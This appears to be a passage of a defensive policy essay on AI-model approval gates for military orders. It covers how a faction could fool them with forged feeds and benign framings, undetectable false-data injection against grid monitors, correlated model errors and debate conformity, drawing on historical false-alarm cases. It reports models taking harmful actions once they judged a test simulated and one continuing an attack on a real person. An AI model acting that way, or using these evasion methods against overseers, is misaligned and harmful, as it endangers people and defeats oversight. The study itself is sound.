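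Some refusals in AISI's scenarios were principled. Opus 5 described one possible attack as "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". But a low attack rate does not always mean that a model refused. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles. A model asked for approval faces no such obstacles, since it only has to answer yes.

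When models are principled, the faction does best to ask for something that is sometimes right. A lawful government may need soldiers around its parliament during a real attack, so a model that always refused such an order would leave the members undefended. Anthropic wrote in its July account that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation. This applies to a cordon in a way that it does not to a massacre, and a faction that only needs to delay a vote can ask for a cordon.

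Principled refusal also depends on how the order describes the act. A model with a firm rule against obstructing a legislature can apply that rule only if it recognises the obstruction. The rescue framing presents detention as transport to safety, and the exercise framing presents the legislature as not real. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, both took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the result does not show that they would attack real systems, but it suggests that a model can stop objecting to an act once it concludes that the act isn't real.

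A rule about what the troops will do would be harder to evade than one about the order's purpose. For example, the approving models could refuse any order, including one for a declared exercise, that puts an armed unit between members of parliament and their chamber on the day of a vote without the speaker's consent. Calling the operation an emergency, a rescue or a drill would then not change their answer. The faction would instead have to mislead the models about the location, the date or the speaker's consent. The parliament could confirm all three to the models, given a channel the faction did not control.

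## Can better or more varied models detect a false feed by themselves?

If the parliament cannot reach the models directly, the models have only the faction's feed and what they learned in training. A capable model can still check the feed in several ways, though a careful forger can prepare for each of them.

### Four checks that need no second channel

| What the model uses | What it could catch at the parliament | How a careful forger would respond |
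|---|---|---|
| Contradictions within the feed | Footage shows gunmen coming through the east entrance, but the door sensor there recorded nobody | Alter the door record too, or leave it out |
| Background knowledge | The trees outside the windows are in full leaf, although it is January | Start from real footage of the building, recorded on a similar day |
| Implausibility of the request | The attack begins an hour before a close vote, and the order sends troops to the chamber instead of the entrance | Omit the vote, ask for a small cordon, and file reports of threats for weeks beforehand |
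| Refusal to decide without more evidence | The summary cites no recording, so the model asks for one | Supply more material from the same false source and insist that lives depend on an immediate answer |

Models do not always use the background knowledge they have. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models short false passages about questions of fact, common sense and morality. Reading a relevant false passage lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. They then had three copies of a model read the same passage, debate and vote. A one-sentence warning in the prompt that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points and did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

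A gate could easily include such a warning. But the warning worked by making the models rely more on what they had learned in training, which often included the answers to these questions. A model asked about this morning's events at the parliament could rely only on how rare such attacks are, and that would count against a real alarm as much as a false one.

The faction has less freedom to vary the request, because it needs soldiers at the doors whatever story it tells. Suspicious timing is weak evidence, though, since real attackers also choose days when the members are present. It is a better reason to ask for more evidence than to reject the order.

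The value of a refusal to decide depends on what happens next. If the troops stay where they are, a two-hour delay may be enough to save the vote, but in a real attack the same delay could cost lives. If the gate passes undecided cases to a senior officer, that officer may belong to the faction. Other people's opinions can also lead a model to abandon a justified refusal. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that investigated incidents and assigned responsibility. The agents left more cases unresolved as the physical evidence got worse, which was the right response. When they could also read what others believed, they wrongly assigned blame in some cases they would otherwise have left unresolved. Seeing these beliefs added 4 false attributions when the evidence was best and 60 when it was worst, and it never increased the number of correct ones. An intelligence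 officer's opinion that an attack is under way could have a similar effect on an approving model.

### Three meters that agree

Power grids show exactly how a forger can defeat a search for contradictions. Control centres estimate the state of a grid from many meters, and their software looks for readings that do not fit the rest. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed how an attacker can alter the estimate without changing the result of this check.

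Suppose three equally reliable meters measure the same flow of power and all read 50. The best estimate is their average, and each meter's residual is its reading minus that estimate, so all the residuals are zero. If an attacker changes one reading to 60, the average rises to 53.3, and the residuals become 6.7, −3.3 and −3.3. The software raises an alarm if the residuals, taken together, exceed a threshold. If the attacker changes all three readings to 60, the average is 60 and every residual is zero again, although the estimate is now wrong by 10.

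Changing two readings moves the average to 56.7 and the residuals to 3.3, 3.3 and −6.7. The correct reading now has the largest residual, so software that discards the largest outlier would remove it and keep two false readings that agree perfectly.

The general result covers any number of meters. Let *x* be the unknown state of the grid, *z* the list of readings, and *H* the matrix that relates them according to the grid's layout, so that *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *e* is ordinary measurement error. The software finds the estimate *x̂* that fits best and examines the residuals, *z* − *Hx̂*. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is *x̂* + *c*, and the new residuals are

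(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

These residuals are the same as they were before the attack, because the false data fits the grid's equations. The check therefore gives the same result, including any small errors the meters already had. In the small case, *H* is a column of three ones and *c* is 10.

Liu and colleagues also prove that with *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always construct such an attack. With three meters and one unknown, this threshold is all three meters. In a large grid, a few well-chosen meters may be enough, because only some meters provide information about any one quantity. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually had to compromise only 10 to give one chosen quantity a specific false value. A military platform with hundreds of feeds may be similarly vulnerable,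 since only a handful would cover the parliament's east entrance.

The attack on the grid is difficult because the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often, and tamper with meters that are often in protected places. The proof also assumes a simplified, linear description of the grid, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experienced operators might still notice something odd.

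No set of equations describes what an attack on a parliament must look like, so the theorem does not carry over directly, and a forger cannot calculate in advance that a forgery will pass. A more capable model can also check for more of the regularities that connect real reports, such as how soon the first radio call follows a gunshot, and the forger has to get all of them right. But no model can tell a real attack from a forgery that exactly reproduces the feed the attack would produce. Better models therefore make successful forgery harder, which may matter a great deal against hurried plotters but less against a faction that has months to prepare and controls the archive of genuine recordings.

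### Different models, similar mistakes

Model diversity catches many reasoning errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different developers solved a set of mathematics problems without seeing one another's work. All four gave the same answer 85% of the time, and those shared answers were right 99.5% of the time. Models that make reasoning errors usually reach different wrong answers, so a shared answer is probably correct.

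The same panel did worse when its members had learned the same misconception. On graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. Some shared mistakes came from a common habit, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested questions whose answers the system could not conveniently verify, and found that polling did not consistently improve accuracy, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer.

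An approval gate also loses part of the benefit that the jury had in mathematics. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem can be almost any number, but the only wrong verdict on a baseless order is approval, so models that make this mistake for quite different reasons will still agree.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This measure excludes questions that either model got right, so accurate models do not look similar just because they both know the answers. Even so, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, including models with different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend with a different measure. Upgrading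 every model on a panel may therefore reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones harder for the panel to catch.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A concurrence requirement could let a single correct model block a wrong order, but with 15 models it would also block a great many justified orders.

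Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong together on about 3% of questions, far more than their pairwise correlations implied. The gap remained when the group contained only one model from each provider.

Choosing the panel carefully may help, but the developers' names are a poor guide to which models make different errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's deviations from the expected answers had a correlation of only 0.12, while the correlations among a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. But among the different models compared in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two with the most similar errors came from different families. A state would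 have to measure which models fail together on tasks like its own, and measure again whenever a developer updated one.

Mixing strong and weak models is another option. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

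Even if the state found three models whose mistakes were completely uncorrelated, they would not protect it against a complete forgery, which does not depend on anyone misreading it. Three perfect interpreters would all approve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a related point about software testing: models from several vendors do reduce failures, but a panel of any size still judges the software against a specification it did not write and cannot question.

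Diversity is more useful when the forger has made a mistake. If each of three models had an independent 10% chance of noticing that the flag in the footage was wrong, there would be a 27% chance that at least one would notice and stop the order. Models that learned from different material may be more likely to know different things about the building, so diversity would still help somewhat even if their reasoning errors were similar.

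### Should the models discuss the order?

Several research groups have tested whether models can catch a false story by comparing what they know, as people often do. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that AI agents with different pieces of evidence could work out what had happened by discussing them. One deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence could ruin the result, and honest agents sometimes kept repeating its claims after it had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own reduced agreement on the false answer but moved the group towards uncertainty rather than the truth.

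The three models at the parliament have no separate pieces to combine, and theory suggests that debate is unlikely to help them. According to the review in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues (2025) proved that debate converges on the truth if it starts from a correct seed, and Choi and colleagues (2025) proved that debate among similar agents with equal access to one another brings no expected improvement. If the forgery is complete, the models may have no correct view to start from.

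Becker and colleagues found more mixed results in debates among three copies of one model. When one copy had read a false passage, debate was no better than a majority vote. When two or three had read it, debate raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points over voting alone, presumably because it brought out knowledge that the passage had suppressed. But when all three had read it, they were still 16 to 45 points less accurate after debate than a single copy that had not. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote never improved the result. The experiments do not show how a panel of different models would do.

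Discussion can also remove the disagreement that a concurrence requirement depends on. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether pieces of code were correct. The models first voted separately, then read one another's verdicts and reasons and voted again. On the 291 pieces that Shu could follow through every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented on about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous.

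Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity. Asking the judges to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts produced about 80% of the same rise, and showing them the others' verdicts without the reasons produced about 92%. Shu had to drop cases in which a judge's answer was unreadable, and those were more often disputed, so the remaining 291 pieces were easier than average and the size of the effect may differ for harder cases. Still, the result is a good reason for a gate to count the models' first, separate verdicts. Otherwise, a model that rejects the parliament order on first reading might withdraw its objection after seeing two approvals, and the gate would let the troops move.

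A mixed panel may resist this somewhat better than copies of one model. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that groups could lock into a shared bias through conformity, and that mixing different agents made this less common.

#### Reading an authoritative source early or late

If the models have access to a trustworthy source, it might matter when they check it. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, studied a shared record with 16 entries about one fact, 14 of them initially wrong. At each of 116 ordinary steps, a language model read three entries and rewrote one. At another 12 steps, the software replaced an entry with the correct value from an authoritative source. These 12 checks came at the start, at the end or at regular intervals.

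In theory, the early checks should work best. Agents that follow the majority will spread an error while most entries are wrong, but a concentrated burst of corrections can make most entries right, and the agents will then spread the truth. Gupta calculated that ideal majority-followers would finish with 30% of entries wrong after early checks, 46% after late ones and 69% if the checks were spread out.

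The experiment was inconclusive. With GPT-4.1 mini, the averages were 34%, 46% and 60%, in the order the theory predicted. With the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, early checks did worst, at 51%, and late ones best, at 31%. Each combination had only 18 runs, and all of Gupta's planned comparisons were consistent with no difference. The measurement also favored late checks, because the models had no time to overwrite the corrections before the final count.

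Gupta notes that a system can avoid the problem entirely by reading the authoritative value once and writing it to every entry. For a gate, this suggests giving every model a trustworthy report before any of them sees another's verdict. The ordinary steps could not discover the true value, so any correction had to come from outside the discussion. At the parliament, it would have to come from a source the faction does not control.

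### When unanimity is a warning

If the models cannot tell that the feed is false, their agreement might still reveal that something is wrong. In the police line-ups studied by Gunn and colleagues, a rare bias could lead most witnesses to pick the suspect, so further agreement could lower confidence in the suspect's guilt. The table uses their identification rates but assumes that one line-up in 100 is biased, instead of one in 10,000. It also assumes that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before anyone testifies.

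| Witnesses who all pick the suspect | Chance the line-up was biased | Chance the suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 79% |
| 2 | 5% | 92% |
| 3 | 9% | 94% |
| 5 | 24% | 88% |
| 10 | 83% | 59% |

After the third witness, each further witness who agrees adds more suspicion of bias than evidence of guilt. Five witnesses are about 16 times as likely to all pick a guilty suspect in a biased line-up as in a fair one. No number of unanimous witnesses can raise the chance of guilt to 95%.

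Unanimity is a warning sign only when witnesses are unreliable enough that honest ones usually disagree. Competent models given clear evidence may agree nearly every time. If each approves 98% of the time after a real attack and 99% of the time after a forgery, three models will be unanimous 94% of the time after a real attack and 97% of the time after a forgery. Unanimity then multiplies the odds of forgery by only 1.03, which is too little to act on. Similarly, the panel that read false documents about the Titanic agreed about as strongly when every document was false as when every document was true.

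Competent models agree less often on some kinds of questions. Lenz Research, which belongs to a fact-checking company, asked five frontier models to rate 997 real claims on a five-point scale from true to false, and they failed to reach consensus on 63% of them. If five approving models agreed on only 37% of real attacks but on 95% of forged ones, unanimity would multiply the odds that an alarm was forged by about 2.6, raising a 1% chance to about 2.5%. This probably overstates how strongly unanimity would indicate forgery, because models choosing between approval and rejection have fewer ways to disagree than models choosing among five ratings.

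The warning is also hard to act on. Gunn and colleagues recommend an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one where this kind of hidden failure is possible. The Sanhedrin's rule had both limits, since its 23 judges could condemn a defendant only with between 13 and 22 votes. A gate that requires approval from all three models cannot also reject unanimous approval, because it would never act. If it required exactly two approvals, the faction could look for a forgery that passed two models and failed the third. It would be more practical to record each model's confidence and ask for another source when all three are unusually confident about an event that should be confusing. The faction could respond by adding smoke to the footage and a contradictory radio call to lower the models' confidence.

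## What happened when people in separate offices were given the same false information?

Governments relied on separate offices to check one another long before anyone proposed panels of AI models, and sometimes every office received the same false or incomplete account. This happened to German military districts in 1944, American command posts in 1979, intelligence agencies before the Iraq war, and judges of a US surveillance court in 2016 and 2017. The account was discredited within minutes or hours in the first two cases but lasted for years in the other two. The number of people who reviewed it explains little of this difference.

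### The message of 20 July 1944

The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 planned to use the Replacement Army, the reserve force inside Germany, without telling most of its members the real purpose of their orders. The army already had an emergency plan, Operation Valkyrie, for restoring order after heavy bombing or putting down an uprising by forced labourers. In 1943 one of the plotters, Henning von Tresckow, secretly drafted new orders for it. They included a declaration that Hitler was dead and that a treacherous group of party leaders was trying to seize power. An officer who believed this would think he was stopping a coup when he arrested the Nazi leadership.

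At 12:42 a bomb planted by Claus von Stauffenberg exploded in a conference room at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Hitler survived with minor injuries. The plotters in Berlin heard in one telephone call that he was alive and in another, from Stauffenberg, that he was dead. At about four o'clock they sent the Valkyrie orders.

Commanders in many places obeyed. Troops in Vienna and Prague occupied party offices and arrested party and SS officials. In Berlin, Major Otto Ernst Remer's guard battalion received orders to seal off the government quarter and arrest Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Some commanders belonged to the plot, but others believed the message. Their agreement was not evidence that Hitler was dead, because they had all heard it from the same few people.

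Officers learned that the message was false through telephone calls to people outside the plot. General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Replacement Army, rang Hitler's headquarters, learned that Hitler was alive and tried to arrest Stauffenberg, but the plotters locked Fromm up. At about seven, Goebbels arranged for Remer to speak to Hitler by telephone. Remer, who had met Hitler and knew his voice, changed sides, surrounded the plotters' headquarters and helped to retake it by eleven. In Paris, where the military governor had already disarmed the SS, the coup ended once the commander in the west learned that Hitler had survived.

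The plotters had foreseen this danger. General Erich Fellgiebel, who ran army communications, was supposed to isolate the headquarters after the explosion, but he managed this only partly and briefly.

The calls worked because the whole story depended on one fact that a single call could check. If the bomb had killed Hitler, anyone who called the headquarters would have heard that he was dead, and might then have believed the invented part about the party leaders too. Such a check also protects whoever holds power, and here it saved a murderous dictatorship.

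The case closely resembles a concurrence requirement up to the moment when Fromm picked up the telephone. One message misled separate district commanders, most of whom were loyal to the state. An approving model can't check a message with someone else, as Fromm did, unless engineers give it a way to. A familiar voice is also much weaker evidence than it was in 1944, because AI can now imitate voices.

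### Why plotters seize the radio station

False information can also produce agreement among people who do not believe it. Davidson's account of why soldiers go along with coups is based on Singh's *Seizing Power*, which draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose.

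Suppose an officer cares only about avoiding the losing side, and losing would be equally bad on either side. The officer should join the plotters if their chance of winning seems higher than one half, and resist if it seems lower. That chance depends on the other officers, who are making the same calculation. A private message to each of them may not be enough, because nobody knows what the others have heard. A broadcast reaches everyone at once and lets each officer know that the others heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of Singh's argument to the political scientist Michael Chwe. An officer who suspects that the announcement is false may still obey it, expecting colleagues to do so.

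Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that a coup has to "appear to be inevitable", so plotters should take over the main stations and shut down the rest. He called the July 2016 attempt in Turkey a textbook failure. The plotters made the state broadcaster read out their statement, but private channels stayed on the air. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on one of them by video call and asked people to go into the streets.

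Some of the Turkish conscripts and cadets arrested afterwards said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise or responding to a terrorist attack. They had an obvious motive to say so, and the claim is hard to verify for any one soldier. But those who believed their officers soon had reason to doubt them, because they faced crowds of angry civilians.

Unlike Singh's officers, an AI model that votes separately has no reason to fear ending up on the losing side, so making the faction's victory look inevitable should influence it less. But the faction could still use a summary stating that every regional commander has accepted the new government, which might persuade the models that the government is lawful.

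### Four command posts and one computer system

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. According to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the same attack appeared at three other command posts, so it did not seem to be a local fault. The three were the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate, and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

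All four posts were showing the output of one computer system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by congressional auditors, explains that this system processed data from a worldwide network of sensors and sent warnings to American and Canadian command posts. Simulated attack data had entered the system. The matching screens therefore showed only that the system was distributing its messages properly.

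The officers found the error by checking the sensor data. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) recommended sending President Carter a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown described how they did this. Some sensor data went straight to the people who used it, and within a minute officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that it did not fit an attack. The satellites had detected no missile launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed over 200 on their way. Brown stressed that the satellites and radars were working normally, which mattered because a broken radar would also have shown no missiles. Officers conferring by telephone judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

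The accounts differ on how close the forces came to acting. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher state of alert for any nuclear forces, but Wright reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. According to a headline from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown was trying to reassure the president, so his timings deserve some caution, but Wright also reports that the radar sites detected no attack.

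The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that software testing the computers with a simulated attack somehow transferred it to the live display. Newspapers instead reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how the transfer had happened. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software.

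In June 1980, a faulty chip caused false alarms by replacing some of the zeros in NORAD's routine messages with twos, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 missiles. Command centres received different numbers at different times, so anyone who compared them could have seen that something was wrong. Comparing screens in November 1979 would not have revealed the error, because they matched. In June, too, officers called off further action because the sensors showed nothing unusual.

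One of these alarms almost reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told in the middle of the night that 2,200 missiles were coming. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, his assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

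The direct lines might not have been enough on another day. In October 1979, according to GAO, a radar picked up a falling rocket body and generated a false report of a missile launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines for training, and one at first appeared to be heading for the United States. If either event had coincided with the simulated attack, a separate sensor would have seemed to confirm the attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officials might have been jumpier if Soviet tests or a political crisis had occurred at the same time.

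Approving models connected only to NORAD's computers would have had no more to go on than an officer who could see only the screen. The officers did better because engineers had already given them separate, direct lines to the sensors. The same reasoning is behind the use of two types of sensor in missile warning. But the false data of 1979 got in by accident, and nobody was trying to corrupt the direct lines as well.

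### A hundred reports from one man

In November 1999 an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany began telling the country's foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. American officials gave him the codename Curveball. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), German intelligence questioned him and passed its reports to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which translated them and shared them with the CIA. The Germans would not let the Americans interview him. Only one American official met him before the war, and that official came away with doubts.

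The presidential commission on weapons intelligence reconstructed the affair in *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of its report. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball. Earlier assessments had held that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence in a joint estimate that it had them. They attributed the claim about mobile factories to several sources, but the three besides Curveball had supplied one report each. One of the three later took back his story, and the DIA had already declared another a fabricator. The commission also noticed that a steady run of reports in the president's daily briefing seemed to confirm a claim even if they all came from one person.

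Each office tended to assume that another had done the checking. The DIA's collectors saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether Curveball was credible. The CIA's analysts trusted him largely because his account was detailed and technically plausible, although an invented account can be both. A CIA division chief said that a German official privately warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed the warning on but did not think it very important, because he assumed that the agencies had other evidence.

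The reviewers then counted one another's agreement as evidence, although they were all judging Curveball's story. A CIA memo of December 2002 mentioned a meeting at which every participating intelligence service had judged his core reporting reliable. As further confirmation, the memo said that American contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the arms-control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had built such a replica and that only drawings existed.

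Secretary of State Colin Powell spent days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful claims from the speech he would give to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the claim about mobile factories stayed in. CIA officers recall warning the agency's leaders about Curveball, while the leaders deny it or do not remember it. The commission found no evidence that anyone warned Powell.

Investigators disproved Curveball's story after the invasion, when they could reach people and records in Iraq. He had claimed that his office started the secret programme in 1995, but his supervisors said he had lost his job there that year. He had also described an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time. CIA officers did not question him until March 2004. He could not explain to them how mobile factories could have left a site where satellite images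 showed a six-foot wall across the route. The CIA withdrew his reports in May.

A data platform could turn one source into many reports far faster than the DIA did, and could also present the models' earlier verdicts as confirmation. But Curveball's claims supported a general belief about Iraq over three years, during which the agencies could have insisted on meeting him. A gate that must answer within minutes leaves much less time for such checks. Curveball's apparent motive also differed from a faction's. The CIA suspected he lied to gain asylum and found no organisation directing him.

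### Four judges and one case file

The FBI needs permission from a special court to monitor someone in the United States as a suspected agent of a foreign power. The court usually hears only the government's side. Between October 2016 and June 2017 the FBI applied four times to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Senior officials at the FBI and the Justice Department signed each application, and then a different judge approved each one.

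In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. For example, another US agency had told the FBI that Page had been its approved contact for several years, and he had given that agency information about some of the Russian contacts that the FBI held against him. The FBI left this out. Before the last application, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the agency.

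The applications also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account conflicted with important parts of those reports. The later applications described this person as truthful and cooperative but did not mention the conflict. The applications also cited a news article containing similar allegations without telling the judges that Steele had been a source for it, so one source appeared to be two.

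The Inspector General's staff found these problems by looking beyond the applications, examining more than a million documents and interviewing over 100 witnesses. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications had not justified surveillance. The Inspector General did not accept the FBI's explanations for the errors, but he found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had caused it to seek the warrants, so the case does not show that a faction was responsible.

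The Page case resembles an approval gate more closely than the other cases do. The organisation that wanted permission also compiled the file, and the reviewers mostly judged what was in it. The court's staff could ask questions, but the answers came from the government. A fifth judge with the same file would probably have approved too. The judges' agreement is even weaker evidence than separate verdicts from models, because each later judge could see that a colleague had already approved surveillance of Page, whereas a gate can hide the models' verdicts from one another.

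### More reviewers or an outside source?

In all four cases, contact with a source that the supplier of the story did not control eventually exposed the error.

| Case | Outside source | When it reached the people who had to act or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of 1944 | Telephone contact with Hitler's headquarters | Within hours of the Valkyrie orders |
| Missile warning of 1979 | Satellites and radars with direct lines | Within about a minute |
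| Curveball | Former colleagues, travel records and direct questioning | 2003 and 2004, after the invasion |
| Page applications | Documents and witnesses behind the FBI's case file | 2019, after the surveillance had ended |

The two slow cases had many reviewers, including several intelligence services in one and four judges in the other. Most of them read the same material as the others. But four well-known failures cannot prove a general rule. When a second reader catches a false report, there is usually no scandal or official inquiry, so a collection of famous cases will make extra reviewers look less useful than they are.

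The forged Niger documents are a counterexample. In 2001 and 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. The CIA first tried an outside source, sending a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract. But the CIA noted that Wilson's contacts might have been trying to influence the American government, and the visit did not settle the matter.

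In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of the documents. When the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, received them from the United States, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. They had faulty letterheads, forged signatures and the wrong titles for officials. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. A careful reader with a calendar could tell they were forged without contacting Niger.

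A new reviewer can therefore expose a false story without a new source, and a more capable model might likewise catch a forger's mistake. But this forgery was unusually careless, and the reviewer had to see the original documents. One of the CIA's early reports contained what the agency called the agreement's full text, but a typed copy would not have shown the stamps and signatures. The State Department's intelligence bureau had doubted the documents in October, but the CIA still did not examine them properly for months.

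Curveball is a different exception, because an independent source contradicted him before the war and analysts discounted it. Two foreign services had pointed out the wall in 2001, but analysts set the satellite images aside because the rest of his account seemed plausible. They speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone studying satellite images. They had already decided that Iraq was hiding weapons, so they saw even contrary evidence as part of the concealment. Similarly, adding a second channel to a gate will not help if its models treat every disagreement between the channels as enemy deception.

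The outside information also has to reach the person who decides. In the Page case, the FBI had interviewed Steele's source, but the judges knew only what the FBI told them about the interview. A more mundane failure involved another source on the mobile factories, who was a fabricator. The DIA sent out a notice in May 2002 that he was unreliable, but it never attached the notice to his report or withdrew the report. Analysts had to remember the notice, and the report was used in both the October estimate and Powell's speech. A database that recorded where each document's information came from could avoid this by marking every copy and summary when someone discredited the source.

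These cases suggest that an extra reviewer is valuable if that person brings information or a skill that the others lack. They also suggest that an outside source is valuable if the people deciding see its evidence before they act and are willing to change their minds.

### What a person can do that a model cannot

Human reviewers often bring outside information that nobody planned for. Fromm could ring a field marshal, and the Turkish soldiers could see whom they were facing. A German official warned the CIA about Curveball over lunch, although his own service continued to vouch for the reports. When a state adds a fourth officer to a panel, that officer can also make calls, talk to acquaintances and see what is happening outside, but a fourth model that reads the same prompt has none of these sources.

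A model asked to approve troops at the parliament cannot look out of the window for gunmen, hear a rumour on the way to work, or notice that the officer presenting the order seems nervous. It may have no access to anything beyond its prompt. Models can consult only the sources that engineers have connected to them, so the number of models, unlike the number of human reviewers, is not even a rough guide to how many sources they could consult.

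Human reviewers also have weaknesses that models may lack. Remer and his fellow officers risked execution if they backed the losing side. CIA managers were slow to give up on Curveball partly because of how it would look to their superiors. A model has no career to protect and could read all 100 of Curveball's reports and the notes on the satellite images in a few minutes. But it might not give the wall enough weight. In the British tests described earlier, Mythos 5 continued an attack even when it could identify its target as a real person outside the exercise.

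The state could give the models some of the contacts that people have, such as a way to query the speaker's office or a camera on a building across the street. Their safety would then depend on who ran those connections. In 1944 the plotters tried to cut the telephone lines to Hitler's headquarters and only partly succeeded. A faction that controlled the models' network could answer their queries itself, without cutting anything.

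## What makes two inputs independent?

A camera across the street or a line to the speaker's office protects the parliament only if the faction does not control it too. By the most useful test, then, two channels are independent to the extent that nobody who can falsify one can also falsify the other.

Condorcet's theorem requires statistical independence, which is different from resistance to tampering. A statistician would check whether the channels' past errors tended to occur together. That record helps predict accidents, but it doesn't show much about what someone could do on purpose. Two cameras might run for ten years without failing at the same moment, even though one administrator could replace the footage from both in an afternoon.

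To apply the test, the state can list the people and offices able to falsify each channel, directly or by giving an order. Two channels are fully independent when no name appears on both lists. For the parliament's own cameras, the list might contain the guard commander, the interior ministry's database administrators and the minister. For gunshot microphones owned by the city, it might contain the head of the fire service, a software contractor and the mayor. These lists do not overlap unless, for example, the contractor also runs the ministry's servers.

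In practice, the lists of people who could falsify each input usually overlap, so independence comes in degrees. An overlap is less serious if the shared person would need weeks of work and several accomplices to falsify both inputs than if they could do it with a single command. Even without any overlap, a faction could falsify both inputs by recruiting both the guard commander and the contractor, but having to recruit in two places makes the plot harder and riskier.

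### Six places where channels can join

Suppose the parliament adds the city's microphones as a second channel. To be independent, the two channels need to be separate at every step from the event to the model's verdict, but they may look separate at any of these steps when they are not.

Two sensors should respond to different physical signals. Fog can blind a camera without affecting a microphone, so an accident will rarely mislead both. But a staged event can easily mislead both. If two men fire blanks in a corridor, the cameras record real men with rifles and the microphones record real gunshots. Both evidence roots are genuine recordings from sensors that nobody has tampered with.

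The sensors should also have **different owners**. The ministry owns the cameras and the city owns the microphones, but an emergency law might place city services under the minister's orders. If the head of state declared an emergency, the minister would then control both channels, at the time when it matters most to the gate that they are separate.

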